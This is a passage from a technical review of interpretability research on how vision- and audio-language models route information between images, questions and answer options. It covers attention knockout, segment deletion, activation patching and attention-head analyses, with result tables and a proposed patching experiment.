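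Text-only models answer multiple-choice questions in similar steps. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes a two-stage computation in which a model first picks an option and then ties it to a letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined "correct letter heads" in Chinchilla, a large text model. At the last token, these attention heads read the label of the correct option. The last step of the option route may therefore come from the multiple-choice format and have little to do with interleaved inputs. If the model had to answer "the violin" instead of "C", it would not need to look up a letter, and this route might weaken or disappear.

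These heads suggest that blocking the wrong options can raise the right letter's probability by lowering the wrong letters' scores, as well as by strengthening the remaining attention links. Suppose the right letter has a score of 2 before the softmax and the other three have scores of 1, 0 and 0, which gives the right letter a probability of 0.61. If the last token can no longer read the wrong letters and their scores each drop by 1, that probability rises to 0.81, although the right letter's score is still 2.

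Suharitdamrong and colleagues conclude that the options compete. The letters do compete in this example, but the same rise would occur even if the wrong options contained no information about the candidates. A more specific test would stop the wrong options from reading their candidates while still letting the last token read every option. The published experiments block only links into the correct option, so they do not show what information reaches the wrong options.

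### Where the routes meet

Single clips also show two routes once the question block is divided, so where the routes meet is a more reliable difference than how many there are. They meet at the correct option for a single clip, but only at the last token for interleaved items. That token receives information from the reference, the correct option and the wrong options.

The causal mask doesn't force this difference, because the options come after all the evidence in both layouts. The model could compare the violin photograph with the violin recording at option C's tokens and pass the result on to later tokens. The small Reference → Correct option effect suggests that this happens to some extent.

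One possible explanation is the wording of the options. An option such as "The man with grey hair" describes what to look for in the clip. "Third image" only points to another segment, so the model has to retrieve that segment's content before it can make a comparison in the option. By then, most of the comparison may already have taken place in the reference.

If the difference comes from how the benchmarks word their options, replacing "third image" with "violin" should move the meeting point to the correct option, even though the prompt would still have five media items. If the routes still met at the last token, the number of inputs would be the more likely cause. Until someone runs this comparison, either could explain the difference.

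### Dropping segments once they have been read

Suharitdamrong and colleagues also ran their deletion test on interleaved prompts. They deleted the candidates after layer 25 of 36, the question text after layer 29 and the reference after layer 31. They used Animal Recognition, which was part of the knockout analysis, and two new tasks on birds and vehicles. Converted from percentages into numbers of correct answers, their results are:

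| Task and reference | Questions | Nothing deleted | Candidates deleted | Question deleted | Reference deleted | All three deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, sound | 100 | 61 | 63 | 62 | 63 | 63 |
| Animals, picture | 100 | 38 | 39 | 38 | 40 | 38 |
| Birds, sound | 102 | 30 | 33 | 31 | 30 | 33 |
| Birds, picture | 98 | 33 | 31 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Vehicles, sound | 105 | 49 | 50 | 47 | 49 | 49 |
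| Vehicles, picture | 95 | 22 | 24 | 23 | 24 | 23 |
| Total | 600 | 233 | 240 | 235 | 239 | 239 |

No single result changed by more than three questions, so the apparent improvements are probably noise. Matching a picture to the sound of a vehicle is also a poor test of the effect of deleting the evidence, because the model got only 22 of 95 questions right, slightly fewer than guessing would give, and could hardly do worse. Matching an animal sound to a picture is a much better test, because the model scored 61% and its score had plenty of room to fall.

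Random guessing would give about 150 right answers out of 600. The total did not drop far below 233, as it would have if the late layers had depended on the deleted segments for most questions. This is good evidence that the model depends little on the original tokens after these layers.

The deletions show the layer by which content has been transferred, but not the route it took. The result would be the same if the last token had attended directly to the photographs in layer 20, so the evidence against a direct route comes from the knockout curves. The chosen layers may also be later than necessary. If the question's content goes only to the reference in the middle layers, deleting the question text well before layer 29 should not reduce accuracy. The published table gives one cutoff per segment. Moving each cutoff earlier until accuracy fell would show when the transfer ends, and whether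 it ends earlier for the candidates than for the reference.

Deleting all three segments cut prompt processing time by only 5%, from 559 to 531 milliseconds. Removing image tokens earlier saves more time but is riskier, as Lee and colleagues showed with multiple images. If candidates exchange content with each other and with the reference in the middle layers, early pruning removes tokens before their content reaches other segments.

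### Does the reference collect content because it comes late?

Suharitdamrong and colleagues think the reference's position explains its role, because under a causal mask a later segment can attend to more of the prompt and is therefore better placed to collect content. They add that image and audio tokens come to resemble word vectors in the middle layers, as Kim, Kim and Han found for video, and that this resemblance may help other segments use the tokens' content.

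A segment can't receive information from what comes after it, so a late position is necessary for collecting information, but it doesn't fully explain which segments do so. The last token comes after everything else but receives almost nothing directly from the candidates. Similarly, the options don't receive information from the question that precedes them, nor does the question receive any from the candidates before it.

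The main analysis can't separate the effect of an item's position from that of its role, because the reference is always the last item before the options. The appendix mentions a separate analysis of the other orders, but its results are broken down only by task and by whether the reference is a sound or a picture. The breakdown by type of reference is labelled "input ordering", so readers could easily mistake it for the missing analysis of the other orders.

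In all 303 remaining samples, the reference comes before the candidates, so the route Candidates → Reference → Last can't exist and the model must compare the items somewhere else.

Some of these samples could provide a first check without any new prompts. Three tasks contain both the main order and the order "reference, candidates, question": Material Recognition (151 and 35 samples), Music Genre Classification (164 and 36) and Film and Music Matching (147 and 53). If information from the candidates reaches the question when the question comes last, position probably matters a lot. If it still goes directly to the options instead, then being the last item before the options is not enough for the question to receive it. But few of these samples would remain after filtering for correct answers.

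The best direct evidence on the effect of input order comes from single images. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same images and yes/no questions in both orders. They blocked attention from the last token to either the question or the image in all 36 layers. When the question came after the image, blocking the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 9.6), and blocking the image had no effect. When the question came first, blocking the question had almost no effect, and blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points (4.0 to 15.2). Blocking the same number of random text tokens changed accuracy by less than a point in both orders.

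The order therefore changed which segment the last token relied on, even with the same content and task. With the question first, the image tokens could attend to it, and their hidden states shifted further from those for the image alone, but the answers did not improve. On NaturalBench, a set of difficult image questions, the model answered every question in a group correctly 27.0% of the time with the question first and 35.1% with the question last. Three other models also did worse with the question first, but Gemma-3-27B did about equally well in both orders. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced the same problem to a narrow band of middle layers. Copying internal states from an image-first run into a question-first run corrected many answers when done in those layers, but had little effect before layer 17.

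*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) tests a matching task in which the first image marks a reference and the second contains the options. On 1,000 items with synthetic squiggles, blocking attention from the second image to the first in selected heads lowered accuracy by 15.2 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and by 24.2 points in InternVL3.5-8B. These drops were larger than those for at least 19 of 20 random sets of heads from the same layers. Here the options attend to the reference, while in AV-Odyssey the reference attended to the options, so the later item attends to the earlier one whichever role it has. But on items that depended on meaning, the same kind of block changed accuracy by at most 3.6 points. The squiggle result may therefore not carry over to the AV-Odyssey tasks, which also depend on meaning because a violin's sound does not resemble its picture.

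A collecting segment can also come before the final segment of the prompt. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) gave 14 models several questions about one image. Information flowed from the image to the earlier questions, and then from those questions to the current one. Asking the questions together also made attention to the relevant part of the image 1% to 55% more focused in all 14 models, even though the earlier questions usually concerned other parts of the scene.

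### When two sources conflict

*Instruction Anchor*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, gives the clearest evidence that a segment's meaning matters as well as its position. In each of its 2,000 prompts, a photograph and a text passage conflict, and the model has to select the source named in the instruction rather than compare the two.

Information from the photograph and the passage collected in the instruction. Blocking its direct flow to the answer had little effect, but blocking its flow to the instruction substantially hurt performance. The pattern held in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two sizes of InternVL3 and the small DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny. Having several inputs is therefore not enough to produce the two routes seen in AV-Odyssey. These prompts have no reference after the instruction and no option letters to look up, so neither route has a counterpart here.

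To see when the model chose between the sources, Zhang, Xu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the instruction tokens. At each layer $\ell$ they found the highest score that any of these tokens gave to the requested source's answer, $S_p^\ell$, and to the competing answer, $S_c^\ell$. They then counted how often the requested answer was ahead in a set of prompts $D$:

$$\text{LDAR}(\ell)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\mathbf{1}\!\left[S_p^\ell>S_c^\ell\right]$$

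When the model followed the instruction, this share rose from about 50% (chance) in early layers to over 95% in deep layers. The early layers seem to bring in content from both sources about equally, while the deeper ones favour the source that the instruction names. When the model failed to follow the instruction, the wrong source's answer became the stronger one in the deep layers. In the layers that mattered most, the instruction tokens and the generated tokens favoured the same answer in more than 90% of cases, including failures. This suggests that the generated tokens mostly carry over a choice already made at the instruction tokens.

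A small number of attention heads strongly influenced this choice. Disabling the 40 highest-ranked heads, about 5% of the total, made Qwen2.5-VL-7B stop following the text in around 60% of the prompts where it had done so before. Strengthening the top 30 corrected up to about 60% of failures. Disabling 30 heads barely changed accuracy on questions about text in images (63.1% to 63.3%) and lowered it slightly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (68.3% to 66.9%). These general tests were not run with 40 heads disabled, so the data do not fully support the claim that disabling 5% of the heads leaves other abilities intact.

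The comparison most relevant to AV-Odyssey is between the words that named the source and the words about the answer's format. The researchers swapped the two groups and also inserted a general passage about being helpful and honest before or between them. Still, only the words naming the source collected much content. All these words came late enough to have access to both sources, so their meaning determined which ones collected the content.

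The same control would work for the musical instruments. A researcher could insert an irrelevant sentence or an unrelated sound between the reference and the candidates, where it would have access to everything that the reference does. If position alone determined which segment collects the candidates' content, the inserted item would collect it instead of the reference. The results with conflicting sources suggest that the reference, the violin recording, would still collect it because the model has to compare the recording with the candidates.

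## Swapping activations to see which route is used

Activation patching leaves every attention link open and changes the content that passes through it. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt with a different right answer, saves some of its hidden states, and copies them into a run on the first prompt. If the answer changes to that of the second prompt, the copied states held information that helps to determine the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends copying states from another prompt, rather than replacing them with zeros or averages, in most situations. The two prompts can differ in only one fact, so the patch affects only the computations that depend on that fact.

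### The procedure and its score

Suppose one drawing shows a circle and another shows a star of the same colour in the same place. The question for both is "What is the shape of the object in the image?"

1. Run the model on the star and save its hidden states. This is the donor run.
2. Run the model on the circle, but at one layer replace the hidden states of one segment with the saved ones. This is the original run with a patch.
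3. Let the remaining layers work as usual and record the probability of "star".

The model has to answer both prompts correctly, as with the counterfactual pairs described earlier. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) also states this condition. The segments also have to line up token for token. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), both pictures in each pair fill a 768-by-768-pixel canvas, so the two runs have the same length and the last token is in the same position.

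Salazar and colleagues express the result as a restoration score. If $\tilde y$ is the donor's answer,

$$\text{score}=\frac{P_{\text{patched}}(\tilde y)-P_{\text{original}}(\tilde y)}{P_{\text{donor}}(\tilde y)-P_{\text{original}}(\tilde y)}$$

If "star" has a probability of 0.05 in the original run, 0.85 in the donor run and 0.65 after the patch, the score is (0.65 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05), or 0.75. A score of 0 means that the patch left the probability unchanged, and a score of 1 means that it brought the probability to its value in the donor run.

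Scores can fall outside this range, as Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) note in *Where To Look?* for a score of the same form. Salazar and colleagues clip their scores to between 0 and 1, which slightly inflates averages near zero. If half of the prompts score −0.1 and half score 0.1, the average is 0 before clipping and 0.05 after.

The score also understates small effects, because probabilities do not rise in proportion to the logits, the model's raw outputs before the softmax. Suppose "circle" and "star" are the only possible answers. In the example above, a patch that closed half of the gap in logits would raise the probability of "star" only to 0.35, for a score of 0.38. A patch that closed a quarter of the gap would score 0.12. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore trust the difference between the two answers' logits most, but they warn that it can also rise when a patch damages the model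 and lowers its confidence in the original answer.

The second run can also use a corrupted version of the image instead of a different image. The result then depends on the type of corruption. When Kumar S and colleagues restored single tokens in the vision encoder of a Qwen-2.5 model, the most influential token recovered 54% of the lost score on average after one type of noise and 80% after blurring.

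### Why the layer matters

A patch in an early layer can't distinguish the two routes. If the image tokens encode a star from the first layer on, both the question tokens and the last token will receive that information from them, so the answer changes whichever route the model uses.

If the model uses the text-mediated route, patching the image tokens changes the answer only until their information has moved to the question tokens. After that, patching the question tokens changes it instead. If the model uses the direct route, patching the image tokens changes the answer until their information has moved to the last token, and patching the question tokens has no effect at any layer.

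*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) illustrates the problem with patching at a single layer. It reports patching activations between pictures such as a blue banana and a yellow one. In the LLaVA models, patching only the image tokens had 97% to 101% of the effect of patching every token. That result fits either route if image information had not yet reached the question tokens at that layer. In Qwen2-VL, the figure was 70%, so some image information had probably moved into the text tokens by then.

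*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) covers more layers. The prompts asked three models for a safety verdict, and the images in each pair differed in one region. Patching that region's tokens affected the verdict in early layers, but had almost no effect by the layers where patching the last token began to affect it. In between, the information about the region must have been somewhere else. Patching the most important word of the prompt had little effect, so the information was probably spread over several tokens or held in ones that nobody patched.

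### Two routes in one model

Salazar and colleagues used patching to compare three kinds of question in Qwen3-VL-4B: what an object is (recognition), where it is relative to another object (spatial relations), and where it is in the picture (localisation). They asked each kind about both photographs and simple drawings.

Recognition used the direct route. Patching the image tokens changed the answer even deep in the network, and patching the question text had no effect at any layer. For spatial relations, the effect moved from the image tokens to the text and then to the last token, as expected for the text-mediated route. Localisation used the direct route in drawings and the text-mediated route in photographs. Patching three neighbouring layers at once gave the same pattern as patching single layers.

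They also patched all the text tokens in every layer, so that the image tokens represent a circle, for example, while the text tokens come from a run with a star. The last token then has to follow one or the other. In recognition, it followed the image tokens for 100% of drawings and 97% of photographs, but in spatial relations it followed the text tokens for 98% of drawings and 91% of photographs.

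These percentages show which source the answer matches, but the other source may still have some influence. If the image always contributed 60% of the evidence and the text 40%, the answer would match the image every time. For recognition, the layer-by-layer scores are better evidence that the text contributes almost nothing, because they would also reflect changes in probability too small to alter the answer.

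Listing the possible answers made recognition rely more on the text-mediated route. With the options listed, patching the question text in the middle layers changed many answers about drawings to the donor's. This fits the findings on video, where visual content collected in the words of the answer options. Rewording the questions had much less effect. Across four wordings of the question about relations in drawings, the answer followed the text between 86.5% and 98% of the time.

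The results were similar in versions of Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters, where the answer followed the text at least 79% of the time for spatial relations and never for recognition. InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern. LLaVA-1.5-7B differed in using the text-mediated route for localisation even in drawings. Its result for relations in drawings means little, because it answered only 28.5% of those questions correctly and guessing would give 25%.

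### Need, use and sufficiency

Salazar and colleagues then ran two more tests on the same questions. In the first, they replaced the picture with random noise but gave the text tokens the hidden states from a run with the real picture. The model can then answer correctly only if those text states contain enough information. In the second, they used attention knockout, blocking one link in all layers. The last three columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points:

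| Task | Pictures | Answers that follow the patched text | Right answers with a noise image | Image → Last blocked | Image → Text blocked | Text → Last blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawings | 0% | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | 3.3% | 81.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations | Drawings | 98.0% | 100% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations | Photographs | 91.4% | 94.9% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
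| Localisation | Drawings | 0% | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation | Photographs | 89.9% | 95.8% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

In recognition, the last token follows the image almost every time, yet stopping it from reading the image does not reduce accuracy. The noise test shows that in an ordinary run the text tokens also pick up enough information to name the object, and the last token can use that information when nothing in the image contradicts it. The knockout result alone would therefore understate the importance of the direct route.

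The three methods therefore test different things. Knockout tests whether the model needs a link. Patching between two real images tests whether the model uses a segment's content when all links are open. Patching into a run with a corrupted image tests whether a segment's content is sufficient.

The 81.9% for photographs probably understates the information in the text, since the figure was 91.7% when a plain black or white image replaced the noise. For localisation in drawings, accuracy was 100% but the restoration score was only 0.08, because the model's most probable word was "center" for 399 of the 400 drawings. The right direction was still the most probable of the four allowed words, so the low score reflects the form of the answer, not missing information.

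The model can also answer some questions without the text-mediated route. With Image → Text blocked, it still answered about 50% of the questions about relations in photographs correctly, compared with 26% when given a black image. The additional image information may have come through the direct route or through the marker tokens that Salazar and colleagues left out of their segments. Blocking both Image → Last and Image → Text would help to separate these explanations, because only the markers would remain.

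### When the text holds a location

LLaVA-1.5-7B fits this scheme less easily. According to Salazar and colleagues, it too recognises objects by the direct route. But when they blocked Image → Text, its accuracy on drawings of shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score without an image. Blocking Image → Last lowered accuracy by only half a point. It is unclear why the model would need the text to read the image if patching the text changes nothing.

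The text may hold the object's location, which determines where the last token attends. Patching detects only information that differs between the two runs, and the circle and the star are in the same place, so patching the location from one run into the other would change nothing.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found this division of labour in Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed the model a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked, for example, "What is the letter inside the star?" The original and donor runs used different images and asked about different shapes, chosen so that each kind of information would lead to a different letter. If the swapped-in activations carried the donor's answer, the model would give that letter. If they carried only the position of the donor's panel, the model would give the letter at that position in the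 original image.

Patching the token at which the model predicts its answer left the answer unchanged in at least 99.6% of cases up to layer 20. From layer 23 to layer 29, the patch made the model give the letter at the donor's position in the original image, and from layer 30 on, the donor's own letter. The model therefore stored a location at this token first, then retrieved the letter from the image. The location came from the question, where the model had already matched the request to a panel at the word for the shape. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same sequence at the last token in every model and setting tested.

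In this task the model uses both routes for one answer. The location passes through the text, and the last token gets the letter directly from the image. A pair of images that changes the letters but leaves the shapes in place would reveal only the direct route. Salazar and colleagues' recognition pairs have this limitation, at least for drawings.

### The earlier disagreement about single images

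Neo and colleagues found a direct route from the image to the last token, while Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found that the image content passed through the question. Salazar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the tasks. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name objects without listing possible answers, and patching shows a direct route in that case. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues included questions about position and questions that named two possible answers, both of which favour the route through the text.

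Both studies also relied on knockout, which can activate a fallback route. So did *What's in the Image?* (2024), which stopped generated words from reading the image and found that visual information could still reach them through the prompt's text. This is good evidence that the text holds a usable summary of the picture, but weaker evidence that the model relies on this summary when it can also read the image.

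The explanation is plausible but incomplete for the LLaVA models that both groups studied. Neo and colleagues' model did noticeably worse without the direct route, so it relied partly on that route. In Salazar and colleagues' experiments, blocking the direct route barely reduced LLaVA's recognition performance, but their LLaVA knockout results for that task cover only drawings. Repeating all three tests on Neo and colleagues' photographs would show whether the difference comes from the pictures.

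### Fallback routes and backup behaviour in text models

Text models compensate for disabled parts too. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, others that do not normally copy the name did so instead.

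In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter model complete 1,209 factual statements, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on an unrelated prompt. A later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score (logit) of the model's top word, also lowered it less. These two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

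Salazar and colleagues describe rerouting in vision-language models as a stronger form of this behaviour, because accuracy hardly fell. The comparison is uneven, since accuracy can stay the same even when compensation is only partial. Suppose the right word leads by 6 logits, and one component adds 10 to that lead while the rest of the model subtracts 4. Removing the component would leave the right word 4 behind. If other parts then restore 70% of the loss, or 7 logits, the right word leads by 3 and the answer is still right. Measuring logits after the knockout would show how complete the rerouting is.

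It is also unclear whether disabling a head switches anything else on. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a head that adds 0.5 to the right word's logit. Disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the network seems to have repaired the other 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such repair comes from counterweights, units that oppose the head all the time. In the example, a later unit would have been subtracting 0.3 in response to the head, and it stops when the head is disabled.

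To test this, they weakened or reversed a component's signal in steps while four text models judged statements true or false. A unit that switches on would do nothing until the signal became weak enough, while a counterweight would respond in proportion to the change. Of the 81 units tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at two others fairly well. The units were selected based on the words they promote or suppress, so these proportions may not hold for the whole network.

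The fallback in vision-language models could work in a similarly passive way. The noise test shows that the text tokens already contain the answer before the image is blocked. Blocking the image then raises the text's share of attention because the remaining weights are rescaled. To test this, a researcher could weaken the link from the image in steps and patch the text at each step. If the text's influence grew steadily, the model would not need a separate mechanism for switching routes.

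### Swapping the image while the model writes

All these tests concern a single predicted token. But when a model reasons in writing, its own words can become another source of visual information. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) studied this with Qwen2.5-VL-32B in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*. The model received an image of coloured shapes in four quadrants and a correct answer saying which quadrant held, for example, the only red triangle. It then had to reason about how many blue objects were in that quadrant.

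Partway through the reply, the researchers replaced the keys and values of all image tokens with those from a donor image. In the donor image, some objects in that quadrant had different colours, which changed the correct count. The question and the reply so far kept the states computed from the original image.

Swapping activations before the model wrote the first colour it needed made more answers match the donor's count, but swapping them after the model had stated enough colours to determine the count did not. Knockout gave the same pattern. When the question had been able to read the image, blocking the reply's access to the image lowered accuracy by 16.7 points at the earlier stage and did not change it at the later one.

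Two controls make general disruption an unlikely explanation. Swapping in states from the same image reproduced the reply token for token in all 59 cases checked. Changing the colour of an object in another quadrant lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.3 to 4.6).

The simplest explanation is that the model gets the colours directly from the image until it has written them down, and then from its own text. But the later swap also comes further into the reply, when the model may already have computed the count, so Osaka and colleagues do not claim that writing the colours caused the change.

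They also found that the text carries more than its visible words. They gave the model the same first 64 tokens of a reply twice, once after letting the question read the image and once after preventing it. Blocking the image from then on lowered performance by 6 points in the first case and 14 in the second. The words were identical, so the difference must come from their hidden states, those of the question, or the way the reply continued. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, blocking only the answer's access to the image did not lower performance. That fits the text-mediated route, but also a direct route with a fallback.

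### A proposed patching test for four candidates

Suharitdamrong and colleagues found the two routes for interleaved items by using knockout and by deleting segments in late layers. In their experiments, blocking Candidates → Last had almost no effect. Salazar and colleagues found the same for recognition, even though the model normally uses the direct route there. The last token may therefore normally get information directly from the photographs of the instruments, and get it from the reference or the options when the direct route is blocked. The listed options make this less likely, since listing answers moved recognition towards the text, but only patching can test it.

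The following test is a proposal and not a published experiment. It borrows Gandikota and colleagues' idea of giving every hypothesis its own letter. The recording is a violin in both runs, and the question asks which photograph matches it best. Only one photograph and the order of the options change:

| | Original run | Donor run |
|---|---|---|
| First photograph | Cello | Cello |
| Second photograph | Drum | Drum |
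| Third photograph | Violin | Trumpet |
| Fourth photograph | Flute | Flute |
| Options A, B, C, D | Second, fourth, third, first | First, third, second, fourth |
| Right answer | C (third) | A (first) |

Asking for the best match gives the recording an answer even without the violin, because the cello is the closest remaining instrument.

The researcher patches the reference's tokens, the options' tokens or both, in all layers. The options' segment should include the words after each letter. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) also treats the listed answers as a separate region for patching. When patching only the reference, the researcher has to keep the options' states at their original values, or the patched content would also flow through the options. Heimersheim and Nanda call this kind of restriction path patching.

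The hypotheses predict these answers:

| Hypothesis | Reference patched | Options patched | Both patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last token reads the photographs directly, and the options supply only the letters | C | B | B |
| The reference holds the place of the match, and the options supply only the letters | D | B | A |
| The reference holds the appearance of the match, and each option holds that of its photograph | D | Probably A | A |
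| The options hold the finished comparison | C | A | A |
| The reference and the options both hold the finished match | C or D | A or B | A |

In the second row, for example, the patched reference indicates the first photograph, which the original options label D. If the researcher patches only the options, the reference still indicates the third photograph, which the donor's options label B.

The knockout results favour the second or third row, because they show that both the reference and the correct option receive content from the candidates. The link from the correct candidate to its option slightly favours the third row. B in the last column would be the clearest sign of a direct route that knockout missed.

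A close alternative to the fourth row is that the options hold only the appearance of the photographs, and the last token compares them with the sound. A second pair of runs, with the same photographs but different recordings, would distinguish the two. Patching the options between these runs would change the answer only if the options held a finished comparison, because the photographs' appearance would be the same in both.

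Real results will probably be mixed, so the researcher should report how often the model picks each letter at each layer, along with the differences in logits. Each outcome should also correspond to each letter equally often. Patching the original run with its own states should always give C. Replacing the flute instead of the violin, with the options in their original order, should almost always give C too.

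The filter for correct answers would remove many pairs. If the model were as accurate as it is at matching animal sounds to pictures (61%), then by the know-or-guess calculation it would answer both prompts correctly in about 51% of pairs, leaving about 205 of 400. Choosing a cello for a violin recording is probably harder, so it would be sensible to check the model's accuracy on the donor prompts first.

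## Finding the attention heads that select the right image

Knockout and patching between segments usually treat all the attention heads in a layer as a single unit. But when a question concerns one image out of several, some heads have to pass on more information from that image than from the others. To find these heads, Park and colleagues examined every head in four open models, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Each model has 1,152 heads, with 32 in each of its 36 layers.

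The prompts were the 6,000 questions in ICIR-MCQ, the test set that includes the example of a zebra photograph among unrelated passages. The photographs, captions and object labels come from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes. In the zebra example, the three wrong captions describe other zebra photographs that are not in the prompt, so the model has to find the zebra image and then look at its details.

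### Heads that attend to the right image

Park and colleagues measured attention from the last token of the final mention of "zebra", usually in option D. By then the model has read every image and knows which object to look for. For each head, they added up the attention from this position $p$ to the tokens of each image $I_i$:

$$s_i^{\text{pointer}}=\sum_{j\in I_i}\tilde A_{p,j}$$

A head selects the image whose tokens receive the most attention in total. If the zebra image is the right one and a head gives it 0.30 of its attention, each of four other images 0.05, and the text 0.50, the head selects correctly even though most of its attention goes elsewhere. Heads that reliably select the right image are called pointer heads.

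Park and colleagues approximate the attention weights with $\tilde A$, which they compute from the queries and keys as they leave the head's projection layers. These models add position information after that step, so the score does not reflect any tendency to favour images in certain positions. The model's actual attention may therefore select the right image less often.

Most heads selected the right image at close to the chance rate of 18.3%, with medians of 19.8% to 21.7%. In all four models, the best head was head 10 in layer 21, which selected the right image in 86.6% to 92.2% of prompts. Most other strong pointer heads were in layers 18 to 27.

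Park and colleagues then tested this head on questions from *Visual Haystacks* (Wu, Biamby and colleagues, 2024), such as "For the image containing a truck, is there a dog?" The model has to find the image with the truck and check whether it also contains a dog. Only one image contains a truck, but some of the others contain dogs, so a model that looks for a dog in any image will often answer wrongly. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

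With ten images, the head selected the right one in 79% to 84% of prompts, compared with 57% for CLIP and 65% for SigLIP, two models trained to match pictures with text. A newer retrieval model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, reached 75%. The comparison is uneven because these models summarise each picture in a single vector, while the head compares the word with every patch. Visual Haystacks also takes its photographs from COCO, so the result shows that the head works for a new kind of question but doesn't test whether it works for other kinds of pictures.

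### Heads whose output identifies the image

Because a head can attend to the right image and still pass on little about it, Park and colleagues also tested each head's output, the weighted sum of value vectors that it produces at position $p$:

$$o_p=\sum_j A_{p,j}\,v_j$$

For each head, they trained two small linear maps, $f$ and $g$, which turn the head's output and an image's average token $e_i$ into vectors of 256 numbers. After scaling both vectors to length one, they scored each image by

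$$s_i^{\text{writer}}=f(o_p)\cdot g(e_i)$$

Training raised this score for matching pairs and lowered it for others. The test was to find the target among 1,200 images not used to train the maps. Heads that do well on this test are called writer heads, because their output, which the layer writes into the token's hidden state, contains enough information to identify the image.

The best writer heads found the target 47% to 60% of the time, and the median head 8% to 10%. Random guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time, but the median head's score may reflect only the target's category, such as "zebra", rather than the specific image. In a related test with the same kind of pool, each target had 12 to 16 competitors from its own category on average, and picking at random from the correct category would have succeeded 6% to 9% of the time.

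That related test also shows that the best heads encode more than the object's category. Park and colleagues retrained the maps to find the part of the picture that shows the object, and allowed only competitors of the same category. The top 100 heads still chose correctly in 42% to 48% of cases.

### How far the two lists agree

Between 35 and 47 heads, depending on the model, appear in both the top 100 pointer heads and the top 100 writer heads. Two unrelated rankings would share about $100^2/1152=8.7$, so the two abilities are clearly related, but more than half the heads in each list are missing from the other. Measurement noise explains only a small part of this mismatch. When Park and colleagues ranked the writer heads on two halves of the test data, the two top-100 lists shared 84 to 87 heads.

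The heads that appear only in the writer list might have picked up the image's content from text that had already collected it. To check, Park and colleagues rebuilt these heads' outputs from one group of source tokens at a time:

| Tokens used | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28.5% | 34.6% |
| Target image only | 34.1% | 32.6% |
| Text only | 12.6% | 17.8% |
| Other images only | 0.3% | 0.2% |

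The figures measure how often the trained maps then found the target. Most of the information came directly from the target image. These heads gave the target two to four times as much attention as random heads from the same layers did, but did not reliably give it more attention than every other image received. Modest attention can be enough if the value vectors are informative.

### What happens without these heads

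A map trained by researchers can find information that the model never uses. Park and colleagues therefore removed heads and measured accuracy on Visual Haystacks. They divided the heads into those on both lists, those only on the pointer list and those only on the writer list. In each run, they chose 5 to 30 heads from one group and set their output to zero at every position from the first word of the identifying object to the end of the prompt. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads.

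Removing shared heads had the largest and most consistent effect across the four models. Removing writer-only heads did about as little harm as removing random ones. The effect of removing pointer-only heads varied by model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it was almost no greater than the effect of removing random heads, but in InternVL3.5-8B it matched or exceeded the effect of removing shared heads when at least 25 heads were removed and the prompt had five or more images.

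The most detailed figures come from a fifth model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Apart from the second column, they show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with removing the same number of random heads:

| Images | Accuracy with all heads | 5 shared | 5 pointer-only | 30 shared | 30 pointer-only | 30 writer-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.1% | −12.3 | −1.1 | −21.3 | −13.2 | −1.7 |
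| 3 | 74.1% | −14.4 | −0.7 | −21.0 | −13.6 | −1.7 |
| 5 | 68.5% | −10.0 | −0.5 | −15.6 | −7.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 63.7% | −6.9 | −1.3 | −8.8 | −1.7 | +1.0 |
| 20 | 57.7% | −4.1 | −1.6 | −4.7 | −1.4 | +1.8 |

The effects shrink with more images mainly because accuracy is already close to the 50% expected from guessing. With two images, the model scores 26.1 points above guessing, and five shared heads account for 12.3 of those points (47%). With twenty images, it scores only 7.7 points above guessing, and the same heads account for 4.1 (53%). Their share is between 47% and 60% in every row, so these five heads don't appear to matter less with more images. The share for thirty heads does fall, from over 80% to just over 60%.

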